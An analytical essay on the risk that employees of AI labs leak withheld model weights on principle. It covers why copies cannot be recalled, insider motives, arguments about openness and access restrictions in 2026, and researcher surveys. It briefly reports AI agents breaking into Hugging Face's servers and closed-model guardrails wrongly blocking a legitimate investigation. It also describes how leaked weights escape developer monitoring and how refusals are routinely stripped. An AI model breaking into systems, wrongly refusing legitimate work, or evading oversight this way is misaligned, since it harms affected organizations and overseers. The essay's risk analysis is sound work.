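# Openness advocates inside AI labs and the risk that they leak model weights on principle

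## What a principled weight leak is

A principled weight leak is the unauthorized release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights by an insider who believes that withholding them is wrong. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Some AI companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell only access to the models. Some people who work at these companies may disagree with that policy, and a few of them may be able to reach the weights. How likely such a person is to copy and publish a model depends on people as much as on computer security.

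### Why a copy of the files is enough

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a user's question. Training sets their values by running the model through many examples, according to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. A large model has billions of weights, stored in ordinary computer files. For the leading models, these files reach terabytes (thousands of gigabytes), according to RAND (2024), a research organization that studied how to protect weights.

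Those files hold the expensive part of the work. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Anyone who holds the weights can skip buying the computing power for training, gathering the data and rediscovering the developer's techniques. According to RAND, they would still need the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). Many employees know the architecture, which is small enough to memorize, and a recipient might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway.

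Running a stolen model is harder than the price per token suggests. A model of a terabyte or more needs a good deal of specialized hardware to run at all. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, judges that the largest published models require so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is mostly limited to well-resourced actors. But a single such actor could remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy on to everyone else.

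### Why nobody can recall a public copy

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do when it runs a model on its own machines: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a copy once someone downloads it.

Leaked weights can be run without the developer's monitoring. For its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, Anthropic requires business customers to retain prompts and responses for 30 days, and its software scans these records for signs of sophisticated attacks, Metz reported in November 2026 in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Someone running a leaked copy in a rented data center could choose which records to keep, and Anthropic's software would not scan them.

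Takedown requests help a little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the *International AI Safety Report* that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which deters many casual users. Motivated users can still get it from anyone who saved or reposted it. NTIA points to BitTorrent, a protocol that lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another, with no central host to shut down. The French company Mistral deliberately published one of its models that way. NTIA reasons that legal restrictions are more effective for very large models because their users tend to rely on commercial data centers. A court order could therefore stop open commercial use of a leaked model without removing the copies on private disks.

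A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open release. A leaker therefore overrules the developer's present decision and also removes the option of waiting, for instance until defenders have fixed the software flaws that the model can find.

### Open, sold and restricted models

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its code and training data are public. People often call such models "open source", but most of them are less open than that term implies. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which came with a restrictive license and without the training code. The distinction hardly matters for a leak, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

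A withheld model is one whose developer does not release the weights, whether or not it sells access. Developers offer most withheld models as a service, which customers use through an app or by having their software send requests through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) without giving them the files. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said some companies control every interaction with the helper, while other helpers "you just get to take home". OpenAI's flagship of November 2026, the subject of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), is a withheld model.

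Developers withhold some models from general release and offer them only to customers they choose. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying that general release would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it, and that companies keep "helpful-only" variants of their models that lack the usual safety filters.

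The effect of a leak depends on which of these models gets out. If the model were already on sale, the public would gain a version whose safeguards it could remove. Leaking a restricted or unannounced model would give the public an ability it has never had. If a helpful-only variant leaked, the recipients wouldn't even need to remove the safeguards.

A developer may also take a middle course and share the weights only with approved researchers. Meta did this with its first LLaMA model, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that the weights leaked in March 2023. It makes sense to class such a model as withheld, because the public may not download it, and to class the approved researchers as insiders.

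### Actor, object and motive

In a principled weight leak, an insider leaks the weights of a withheld model because they believe withholding it is wrong. They may think that science should be open, that secrecy concentrates power or that it is unfair to other nations. An insider is an employee, contractor, partner or customer to whom the developer has given access that outsiders lack. The definition excludes leaks of source code or internal memos, which may do the company great damage but don't let the public run the model.

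Motive is the difficult part of the definition. Delaney and colleagues list personal grievance, ideology and espionage among the reasons insiders go rogue, and one person can have several. An engineer who was passed over for promotion, for example, may start to support open science only when leaving the company. A sensible test is whether the person would have released the weights without the belief. Outsiders will often struggle to apply this test, because leakers have good reason to claim a principle afterwards and anonymous leakers may not give a motive.

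Several neighboring acts fall outside the definition:

- A thief who wants money has to find a buyer, and so has a reason to keep the copy scarce.
- A spy delivers the weights to one government and hopes that nobody notices.
- Accidental exposure, such as an unprotected storage folder, involves no decision to release anything.
- A hacker from outside may share the belief but has no permissions to abuse, so that different defenses apply.
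- A person who reports wrongdoing wants the public or a regulator to know what a company did, and can tell them without releasing the model.

Recent events at OpenAI illustrate two of these. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing a court filing, that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI company about to start in Saudi Arabia. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations rather than weights, but the alleged conduct is covert, unlike publication. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* gives an example of reporting wrongdoing. Two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly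 monitoring its newest models during testing, and were told that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible. The story reached the press through messages and interviews, which did not require releasing a model.

An insider who gives the weights to a single foreign laboratory because he believes its country deserves them is a borderline case. His reasoning may be much like a principled leaker's, but he acts as a spy would, and he does not meet the definition because the public does not get the weights.

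A principled leaker wants the world to have the model, so a successful leak will almost certainly become known, even if the leaker's name and reasons do not. Theft and espionage work best when no one finds out, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. It is stronger evidence that no principled leak has succeeded. Failed attempts may still go unreported, because a company that stops an employee in time has little reason to announce it.

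### The chain of conditions

For a principled leak to happen, five things must be true of the same person:

1. The insider thinks that withholding the model is wrong.
2. The insider is willing to break the rules, and probably the law, over it.
3. The insider finds the lawful outlets inadequate, such as arguing inside the company, resigning or speaking in public.
4. The insider has access to the weights.
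5. The insider completes the copy, gets it out and publishes it before anyone intervenes.

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence on insider threats under means, motive and opportunity. The first three conditions usefully divide up motive. The indicators of motive that Delaney and colleagues propose include background checks, security violations and counts of staff whom the company has flagged. These may pick out people who already bend rules, but they would do little to identify a conscientious engineer with a clean record who has come to think the company's policy is unjust.

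Writing B, W, O, A and C for the five conditions in order, the chance that a given insider leaks is

P(leak) = P(B) × P(W given B) × P(O given B and W) × P(A given B, W and O) × P(C given all four).

No factor can exceed one, so the product is never larger than its smallest factor. Even if half the staff share a belief, it produces no leaks if none of them can reach the files. The order in which the conditions arise does not affect the product. For example, a person may well lose faith in the lawful outlets first and become willing to break rules as a result.

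The word "given" matters because the links are not independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that one employee in ten thinks withholding weights is wrong and one in ten can copy them. If the two were independent, one employee in a hundred would be in both groups. The true share could be as low as zero if managers keep outspoken critics away from the files, or as high as one in ten if the researchers who work closest to the model are also the keenest on openness. Separate surveys of belief and counts of permissions cannot show how large the overlap is.

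Insiders' decisions to leak are also not independent, since a single event can anger many of them on the same day. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. Such an order gives everyone who cares about fairness between nations a new reason to object. It may also make internal argument look pointless, because the employer no longer decides. But a ban that covered a company's own foreign staff could also make a leak less likely, because it would cut off access for some of the people with the most reason to resent it. The risk of a leak therefore comes in bursts, and several quiet years are weak evidence about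 the risk in a year when a company or a government does something the company's researchers find intolerable.

### Why the answer matters to both sides

People who fear misuse think one leak defeats every safeguard on the model at once. Refusal training, monitoring and account bans all depend on the developer controlling the only copy. Removing refusals from published weights is now routine. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the jargon for a model that has lost its ability to refuse.

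A leaked model may also be more dangerous than an equally capable one that its developer chose to publish. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter capability limits for open releases than for closed models, because restricted access reduces some of a closed model's risk. A developer that expects to keep control of a model may accept abilities that it would not release openly, and a leaker would make those abilities public.

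People who favor openness may see strict secrecy as harmful in itself. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. One incident does support the companies' argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safety guardrails on closed models, including Claude, misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. On this view, every precaution against leaks does some harm because it leaves fewer people able to examine the most powerful systems. Overestimating the danger from principled insiders would then also be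 harmful, because it would be used to justify unwarranted secrecy and suspicion of staff.

The stakes for both sides depend on how far the withheld models are ahead. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds, a leak mostly gives the public capabilities it would soon have had anyway, and most of the harm and benefit comes in the months before then. The exception would be an ability that the developers of open-weight models decide to leave out.

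## Three reasons an insider may think withholding is wrong

People who object to withheld models mostly give one of three reasons. The first is that outsiders can't check science done on a model they can't access. The second is that secrecy lets a few firms or one government control a decisive technology. The third is that withholding excludes people because of where they live or their citizenship. Companies, officials and well-known researchers all made versions of these complaints in 2025 and 2026. They wanted a policy changed, and an insider who leaks for the same reasons also needs an argument for acting alone.

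### Science that outsiders can check

A scientific result counts for little until other people can test it. A researcher studying a withheld model can send it questions and read the answers, but she can't examine its weights, and she can't rerun her experiment if the company alters or retires the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody can change or retire an open-weight model once it is in use, and that some safety research, including part of the institute's own, needs the weights. On this view, a company that keeps its weights private is asking everyone else to take its safety findings on trust.

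Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025, after seven years, over limits on publishing his research. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained that he thought research on the security and flaws of machine learning should be "open by default", and that DeepMind's leaders had made it steadily harder to get such papers approved. He had kept publishing only by forcing his papers through, "regardless of what the rules say".

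Carlini's support for openness does not extend to releasing model weights. He says he shares Anthropic's philosophy on publishing security work, under which safety findings are research and should be public, while training the best models and designing products are not research and stay private. An insider can sincerely believe the science argument, and even bend internal rules for it, without thinking anyone should publish the model.

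One reply to the argument is that scientists need more than the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data. A leak would let outsiders examine the finished model but not check how the company made it. Another reply is that researchers can have access without everyone having it. Özcan and colleagues complain that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, and they propose tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety.

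Under tiered access, however, the company usually decides who gets in, and it may prefer friendly researchers to critical ones. Carlini admits that he received special treatment from Anthropic and doesn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. Tiered access is therefore a good argument against publishing the weights, but it doesn't answer the complaint unless someone other than the developer has a say in who may study the model.

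### Power in a few hands

The fullest recent statement of the power argument is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter to US policymakers. The letter followed the announcement of Kimi K3 by Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, which prompted it because the model rivaled the best American ones and was to be free to download. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, the Trump administration was considering a ban on such models. The list of signatories grew quickly, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put it at 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later additions.

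The signatories claim that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying to train their own. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Competition then keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". The signatories also claim that open weights improve safety because many teams can find flaws and build defenses. They argue that a small number of closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders may not notice when one fails.

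The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They accept that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns.

This makes the letter poor support for a leaker. The companies defended the freedom to publish one's own weights and did not ask anyone to publish a withheld model. OpenAI and Google signed while keeping the weights of their strongest models private. Forlini also doubts the signatories' motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit, which builds on other companies' models, would welcome cheaper ones. Such business interests are a reason not to read the list as 235 moral endorsements of openness, though they don't make the argument wrong.

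Dario Amodei answered for Anthropic three days later in a statement the company published. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He disputed the letter's claim about safeguards and the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he said a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a defense takes years. He wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

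Others had a similar dispute about cyberattacks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Neither side has settled the question with evidence, and the answer may well be different for biology than for software, which a company can patch overnight.

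Amodei's greatest fear is also about concentrated power, but he and the openness advocates disagree about whose power is more dangerous. He worries that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build stronger models than the US and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people.

The power argument is stronger when it concerns governments as well as firms, and events in June 2026 gave it some support. Nairametrics' *White House asks OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 access* (2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that US officials were approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that he said publicly he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked the government picking the customers. That spring, The Next Web's *Europe's finance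 ministers are about to discuss an AI model* had reported that the White House was using Anthropic's Mythos through the National Security Agency while blocking the company from offering it more widely. An insider could reasonably conclude that the state was reserving a powerful tool for itself.

Publishing the weights would be an odd remedy, though, because it would take nothing away from whoever already has them. The company and the government would keep the model, the data centers and the staff building the next one. Everyone else would get a copy, but what they could do with it would depend on their hardware, so the largest gains would go to other strong actors, such as rival states and big companies.

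Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the US without American chips, but that its developers can still get within a few months of the American frontier through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A leak would give them the original model, so an insider who leaked weights to weaken the US government would also strengthen China's.

A leak would spread power less effectively than a lawful open release, because small users would gain less from it. When a developer publishes a model, hosting companies rent it out cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 on the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 on the older Claude models they roughly matched. A legitimate host would probably refuse to serve a stolen model, which would leave a university or small firm with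 no easy way to run it. An intelligence agency with its own data center could still run it easily.

### Exclusion by country and passport

AI-enabled attacks can hit any country, but a US company or the US government may decide who gets the best tools for defense. The people excluded have no say in that decision, and they may be distrusted only because of their nationality. This is the strongest form of the fairness argument, and the US government provided an unusually clear example in June 2026.

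On 12 June, Anthropic received the export control directive that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline days after their launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own foreign employees. Citizens of allied countries were not exempt, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). An engineer from France or India who had helped build Fable in California could no longer lawfully use it. The order did not bar Americans, but they lost access too, because Anthropic had no easy way to sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known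 use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find too. It accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts, and said this order met none of those conditions. People who want dangerous models restricted also criticized the government's approach. Brad Carson, who heads the AI safety campaign group Public First, told CNN it was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", Nairametrics reported.

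On 26 June, Anthropic said that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organizations, TechCentral reported. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a notice quoted by Willison (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). American organizations therefore regained access first, and to the riskier model, since Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Vetting may explain that, but a foreign employee could understandably think that nationality mattered more than danger.

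Europeans had complained about exclusion two months earlier, when Anthropic restricted the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, to chosen partners. The Next Web reported that the only bank named at the launch was JPMorgan Chase, an American bank. Europe's finance ministers met to discuss the model without having access to it, and a senior EU official said that governments were hearing only rumors about what it could do. Sandro Gozi, a French member of the European Parliament, said in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Europe "must not be excluded" from technology essential to its cybersecurity.

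Gozi wanted Europe to have access and to stop depending on foreign companies. Neither requires publishing the weights. Anthropic partly met the complaint when it agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, was worried about Mythos spreading. "If it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad," she said in April, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. An insider who leaked the model on Europe's behalf would have caused the spread that Lagarde feared.

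National feeling has already contributed to one researcher's departure from an AI company. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned in September 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025), he attributed about 40% of his decision to strong disagreement with the company's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He believed that most of his colleagues would disagree with it too. He said he couldn't share the other 60% because it mostly involved internal information.

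Yao objected to what Anthropic had said about a country and did not mention the company's model weights. He then joined Google DeepMind, which also withholds its strongest models. His case is evidence that a company can lose a researcher's loyalty over its stance on a country, but not that he wanted any model released. He kept Anthropic's secrets even when explaining why he left.

The June order did restrict foreigners, so defenders of withholding can't simply answer that they restrict dangerous models rather than foreigners. They can answer that the remedy is a fairer rule about who gets access. A leak would also treat countries less equally than it seems to, because those with few data centers would struggle to run the model, while their hospitals and banks would face attackers who could. People without data centers catch up by lawful means. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of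 findings from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

### From "this should be released" to "I may release it"

Even if one of these arguments is right and the company ought to publish its model, it doesn't follow that an employee may publish it. A bank clerk who believes the bank should forgive a customer's debt has no right to delete the record, even if the clerk is correct, because the decision belongs to someone else. The clerk may also be wrong about the debt.

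The risk of a mistaken leak grows with the number of people who could leak. Suppose 100 people can copy a model that ought to stay private, and each has a 2% chance of mistakenly concluding that the public should have it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Those who judge correctly can't outvote someone who doesn't, because a single release is enough and nobody can undo it. The figure would be lower if colleagues tended to reason alike. Still, an insider tempted to leak should ask why others with the same information and access have held back.

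The science argument does little to justify leaking weights. A scientist's duty to publish covers her own results, but a model's weights are the joint work of many people who have agreed to keep them private. She can also address much of her complaint without a leak, by fighting to publish her papers, pressing for outside access or moving to an employer that lets her publish, as Carlini did.

An insider motivated by fairness has a slightly better case, since foreigners have few lawful ways to challenge an American order. But their governments can negotiate, and the June ban ended after 18 days. The insider also has no mandate from the people he wants to help, and a leak would give the weights to everyone, including those who would attack them.

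The power argument best supports leaking the weights, because on this view the people in charge have no right to decide. If no company or government should hold such a technology alone, then telling the insider to respect his company's decision assumes an authority he disputes. Appealing inside the company means appealing to the party he distrusts. Some of the atomic scientists who passed secrets to the Soviet Union reasoned similarly.

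But the leaker is also one unelected person making an irreversible decision for everyone, which is what he accuses the company of doing. To justify a leak, he would need good evidence that whoever controls the model is about to use it to seize or entrench power, and a reason to think that public copies would prevent this and that exposing the plan would not. It's hard to think of a realistic case in which releasing the weights would do more good than releasing the evidence. The disputes of June 2026 were not close to such a case, because Anthropic disclosed the order the same day, protested in public and had its models back within three weeks.

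People also act on arguments that fail. For an employer, the power argument is the most worrying of the three because it undermines trust in the lawful outlets. An insider who thinks the science is too closed may still believe that management will listen, but one who sees management and the government as the problem has less reason to raise concerns with them. This belief therefore also makes the third condition for a leak, finding the lawful outlets inadequate, more likely to hold.

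### What a leak would add

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and had widened slightly since October 2025. Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap at about three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, but warns that these comparisons use simple test setups rather than the coding tools that models are trained to work with.

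Someone who leaked a model already on sale would therefore risk prison to give the public a few months' head start. The head start would be longer for an unreleased model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, so a leak on the day they got it would have given the public a head start of about five and a half months, if Mythos were an average model.

AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since testing began. It put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, but cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would match the newest jumps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model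 at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

So far, developers of open models have not held back on cyber capability. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If that continues, the public will eventually get something like Mythos whether or not anyone leaks it. A leak would still do serious harm by making that happen sooner. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A leak in April would have ended that period for Mythos almost as soon as it began.

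The four-month estimate does not apply to a model that will have no open equivalent soon. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, helped to write the framework in which Tse and colleagues call for stricter capability limits on open releases than on closed ones. If Z.AI and its competitors apply such limits to biological weapons, for example, a withheld model that knows how to make them might have no open equivalent for years. Leaking it would make that capability public permanently, rather than a few months early. Yet all three arguments for openness apply most strongly to such a model, because outsiders have no substitute to study, its owner keeps an advantage longest, and everyone else is excluded longest. An insider who took the arguments at face value would therefore be most tempted to leak the models that are most dangerous to release.

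## How strongly machine learning researchers hold to openness

Machine learning researchers expect one another to share their work, but they feel much more strongly about papers than about trained models. In a 2019 survey, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while 22% said the same of the trained model. Only the belief that trained models must be shared gives anyone a reason to leak weights. Surveys give a rough idea of how common that belief is among researchers in general, but they are a poorer guide to the staff of companies that withhold their models, because people who care a lot about publishing may avoid or leave such companies.

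### From Merton to preprints

The openness norm is the expectation among researchers that colleagues will share their results, methods, code or models. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of it in a 1942 essay on the values of science. He argued that scientists treat findings as common property, because every discovery builds on earlier ones. The discoverer earns recognition but does not own the result, and should not keep it secret. Merton called this norm "communism", but later writers mostly prefer "communalism". He also noted that it conflicted with an economy that treats technology as private property.

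Merton was writing about scientific findings, and it is less clear whether a model's weights count as findings. A chemist can publish how a drug works without giving away the pills. Weights are like the pills in that a company makes money from them, but anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and other scientists may need them to check a claim about the model. An employer and an openness advocate can therefore both appeal to the traditions of science.

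Machine learning researchers have been unusually enthusiastic about sharing their work. They usually post their papers free online before peer review, and many publish their code too. In 2001 about 40 editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in support of a free rival. In 2018 more than 3,000 researchers, including some at large technology companies, pledged not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that the publisher of *Nature* had announced.

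The boycott is good evidence that researchers care about free access to papers and will act together to defend it. But the signatories gave up little, because they had many other places to publish, and it didn't stop the journal from launching in 2019. The boycott also didn't concern trained models, so a Google engineer could sign the pledge and see no contradiction in Google keeping its search ranking system secret.

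Researchers are less consistent about sharing models, even when no company stands in the way. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on models that interpret satellite images and similar data. They found that 39% came with no weights. About half of those had public code, so a reader who wanted the model would have to try to train it again. Corley and colleagues want authors to release weights or say what prevents it, and they admit they have contributed to the field's poor habits. This is one small subfield, but it is mostly academic and has modest commercial stakes, so sharing weights ought to be easy.

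### The quarrel over GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company said people might use it to produce fake news or spam, and at first released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

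Many researchers objected to the delay. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and others complained that academics could not check its claims. Supporters replied that the field needed practice in holding things back before it built something really dangerous.

The field had few procedures for deciding when to withhold research. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, looked for models in other fields. People who find a flaw in important software often keep it private until the maker has had time to fix it, and biologists sort microorganisms into risk groups with different rules for each. Ovadya and Whittlestone took no position on when to withhold research, but they listed several reasons withholding may fail. One is the "defector problem", in which most researchers agree not to publish something but a few publish it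 anyway to gain a competitive edge. A principled leaker inside an organization would also defeat such an agreement, but without seeking a competitive edge.

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version of the full-size model without waiting for OpenAI to release it. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish another version in July. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, although he had the legal right to publish it.

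People who thought GPT-2 should be public could therefore make something similar themselves, without stealing anything. Few people can do that with today's leading models, which cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. There is no public record of an OpenAI employee leaking GPT-2 in the nine months before its full release. That is weak evidence about today's employees, because OpenAI was small in 2019 and was already releasing the model in stages, so staff who disagreed with the delay only had to wait.

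### What researchers said they must share

The political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, and published the results in 2021. All the respondents had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About 17% of the people invited took part.

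Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was to share various parts of a piece of research. Respondents answered on a six-point scale, where the top point meant that researchers must share the item every time. Eighty-four percent chose the top point for a high-level description of the methods, and 22 percent chose it for the trained model. Respondents in academia and industry did not differ significantly.

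The 22% figure is probably the best available starting point for estimating the share of researchers who believe strongly in releasing weights, but it could be too high or too low. It may be too low because the top answer allows no exceptions. Someone who thinks researchers should nearly always release their models would have chosen a lower answer, but might still be furious that a company withheld a particular model.

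It may also be too high, because the question was about research in general. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, a typical trained model might have sorted photographs or translated sentences. A respondent who wanted every such model released might well make an exception for one that can find and exploit flaws in operating systems. Others may have come to favor openness more strongly since then, as AI companies grew richer and more secretive. The survey can't show which change was larger.

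The similarity between academia and industry is also less informative than it sounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 150 respondents worked in industry and 370 in academia. If the true share overall was 22%, the two groups would have to differ by about 8 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Industry respondents could then have been noticeably less attached to sharing models without the survey detecting it. "Industry" also covered companies that published a lot, and the sample included only people who had published at a conference. It therefore left out engineers who never write papers, some of whom may have access to the weights.

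Zhang and colleagues also found that 59% of respondents supported pre-publication review, in which an institution checks research for possible harms before it appears. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% of them supported review and also thought that researchers must always describe their methods (84% plus 59% exceeds 100% by 43 points). Those respondents saw openness as compatible with someone else checking the work first, so it would be hard for them to defend a leak, which skips every check.

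### What opponents of an employer's decision said they would do

An employee who believes that a company should release its model may still be unwilling to act against the company. The closest evidence from the same survey comes from a question about lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how they would react if their employer decided to work on such weapons. Among those who opposed the decision, 75% said they would avoid the work and 42% would resign or threaten to. Among all respondents, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out publicly.

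Together the two resignation figures imply that about 74% of respondents opposed the decision (31 divided by 42), and so about a third of the opponents would have spoken out in public. These are high numbers for acts that could end a career. But the question was hypothetical, and it is easier to say you would resign than to do it. The phrase "resign or threaten to" also groups resigning with threatening to resign, which is much less risky.

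The reported results do not include leaking as an option, so they don't show whether any respondents would do it. The 25% who would speak out are not necessarily potential leakers, because criticizing an employer in public is often lawful and leaves the decision with the employer.

Refusing to take part also achieves much less against withholding than against weapons work. An engineer who refuses to work on weapons avoids contributing to them, and the project may stall if enough colleagues join her. If she refuses to work on a withheld model, the weights stay private whether or not she is there. Leaving will satisfy someone whose main concern is to avoid taking part in a wrong, but not someone who wants the public to have the model. The survey does not separate these two kinds of opponent.

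The answers support the conclusion that many researchers see lawful responses as natural and available, even in a case most of them consider grave. Withholding a model probably angers fewer people than building autonomous weapons does, so the figures more likely overstate than understate how many would resign over a withheld model.

### What worried researchers in 2024

A later and much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), covers the period after ChatGPT. The team at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 AI preprint authors in June and July 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team then sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three per answer.

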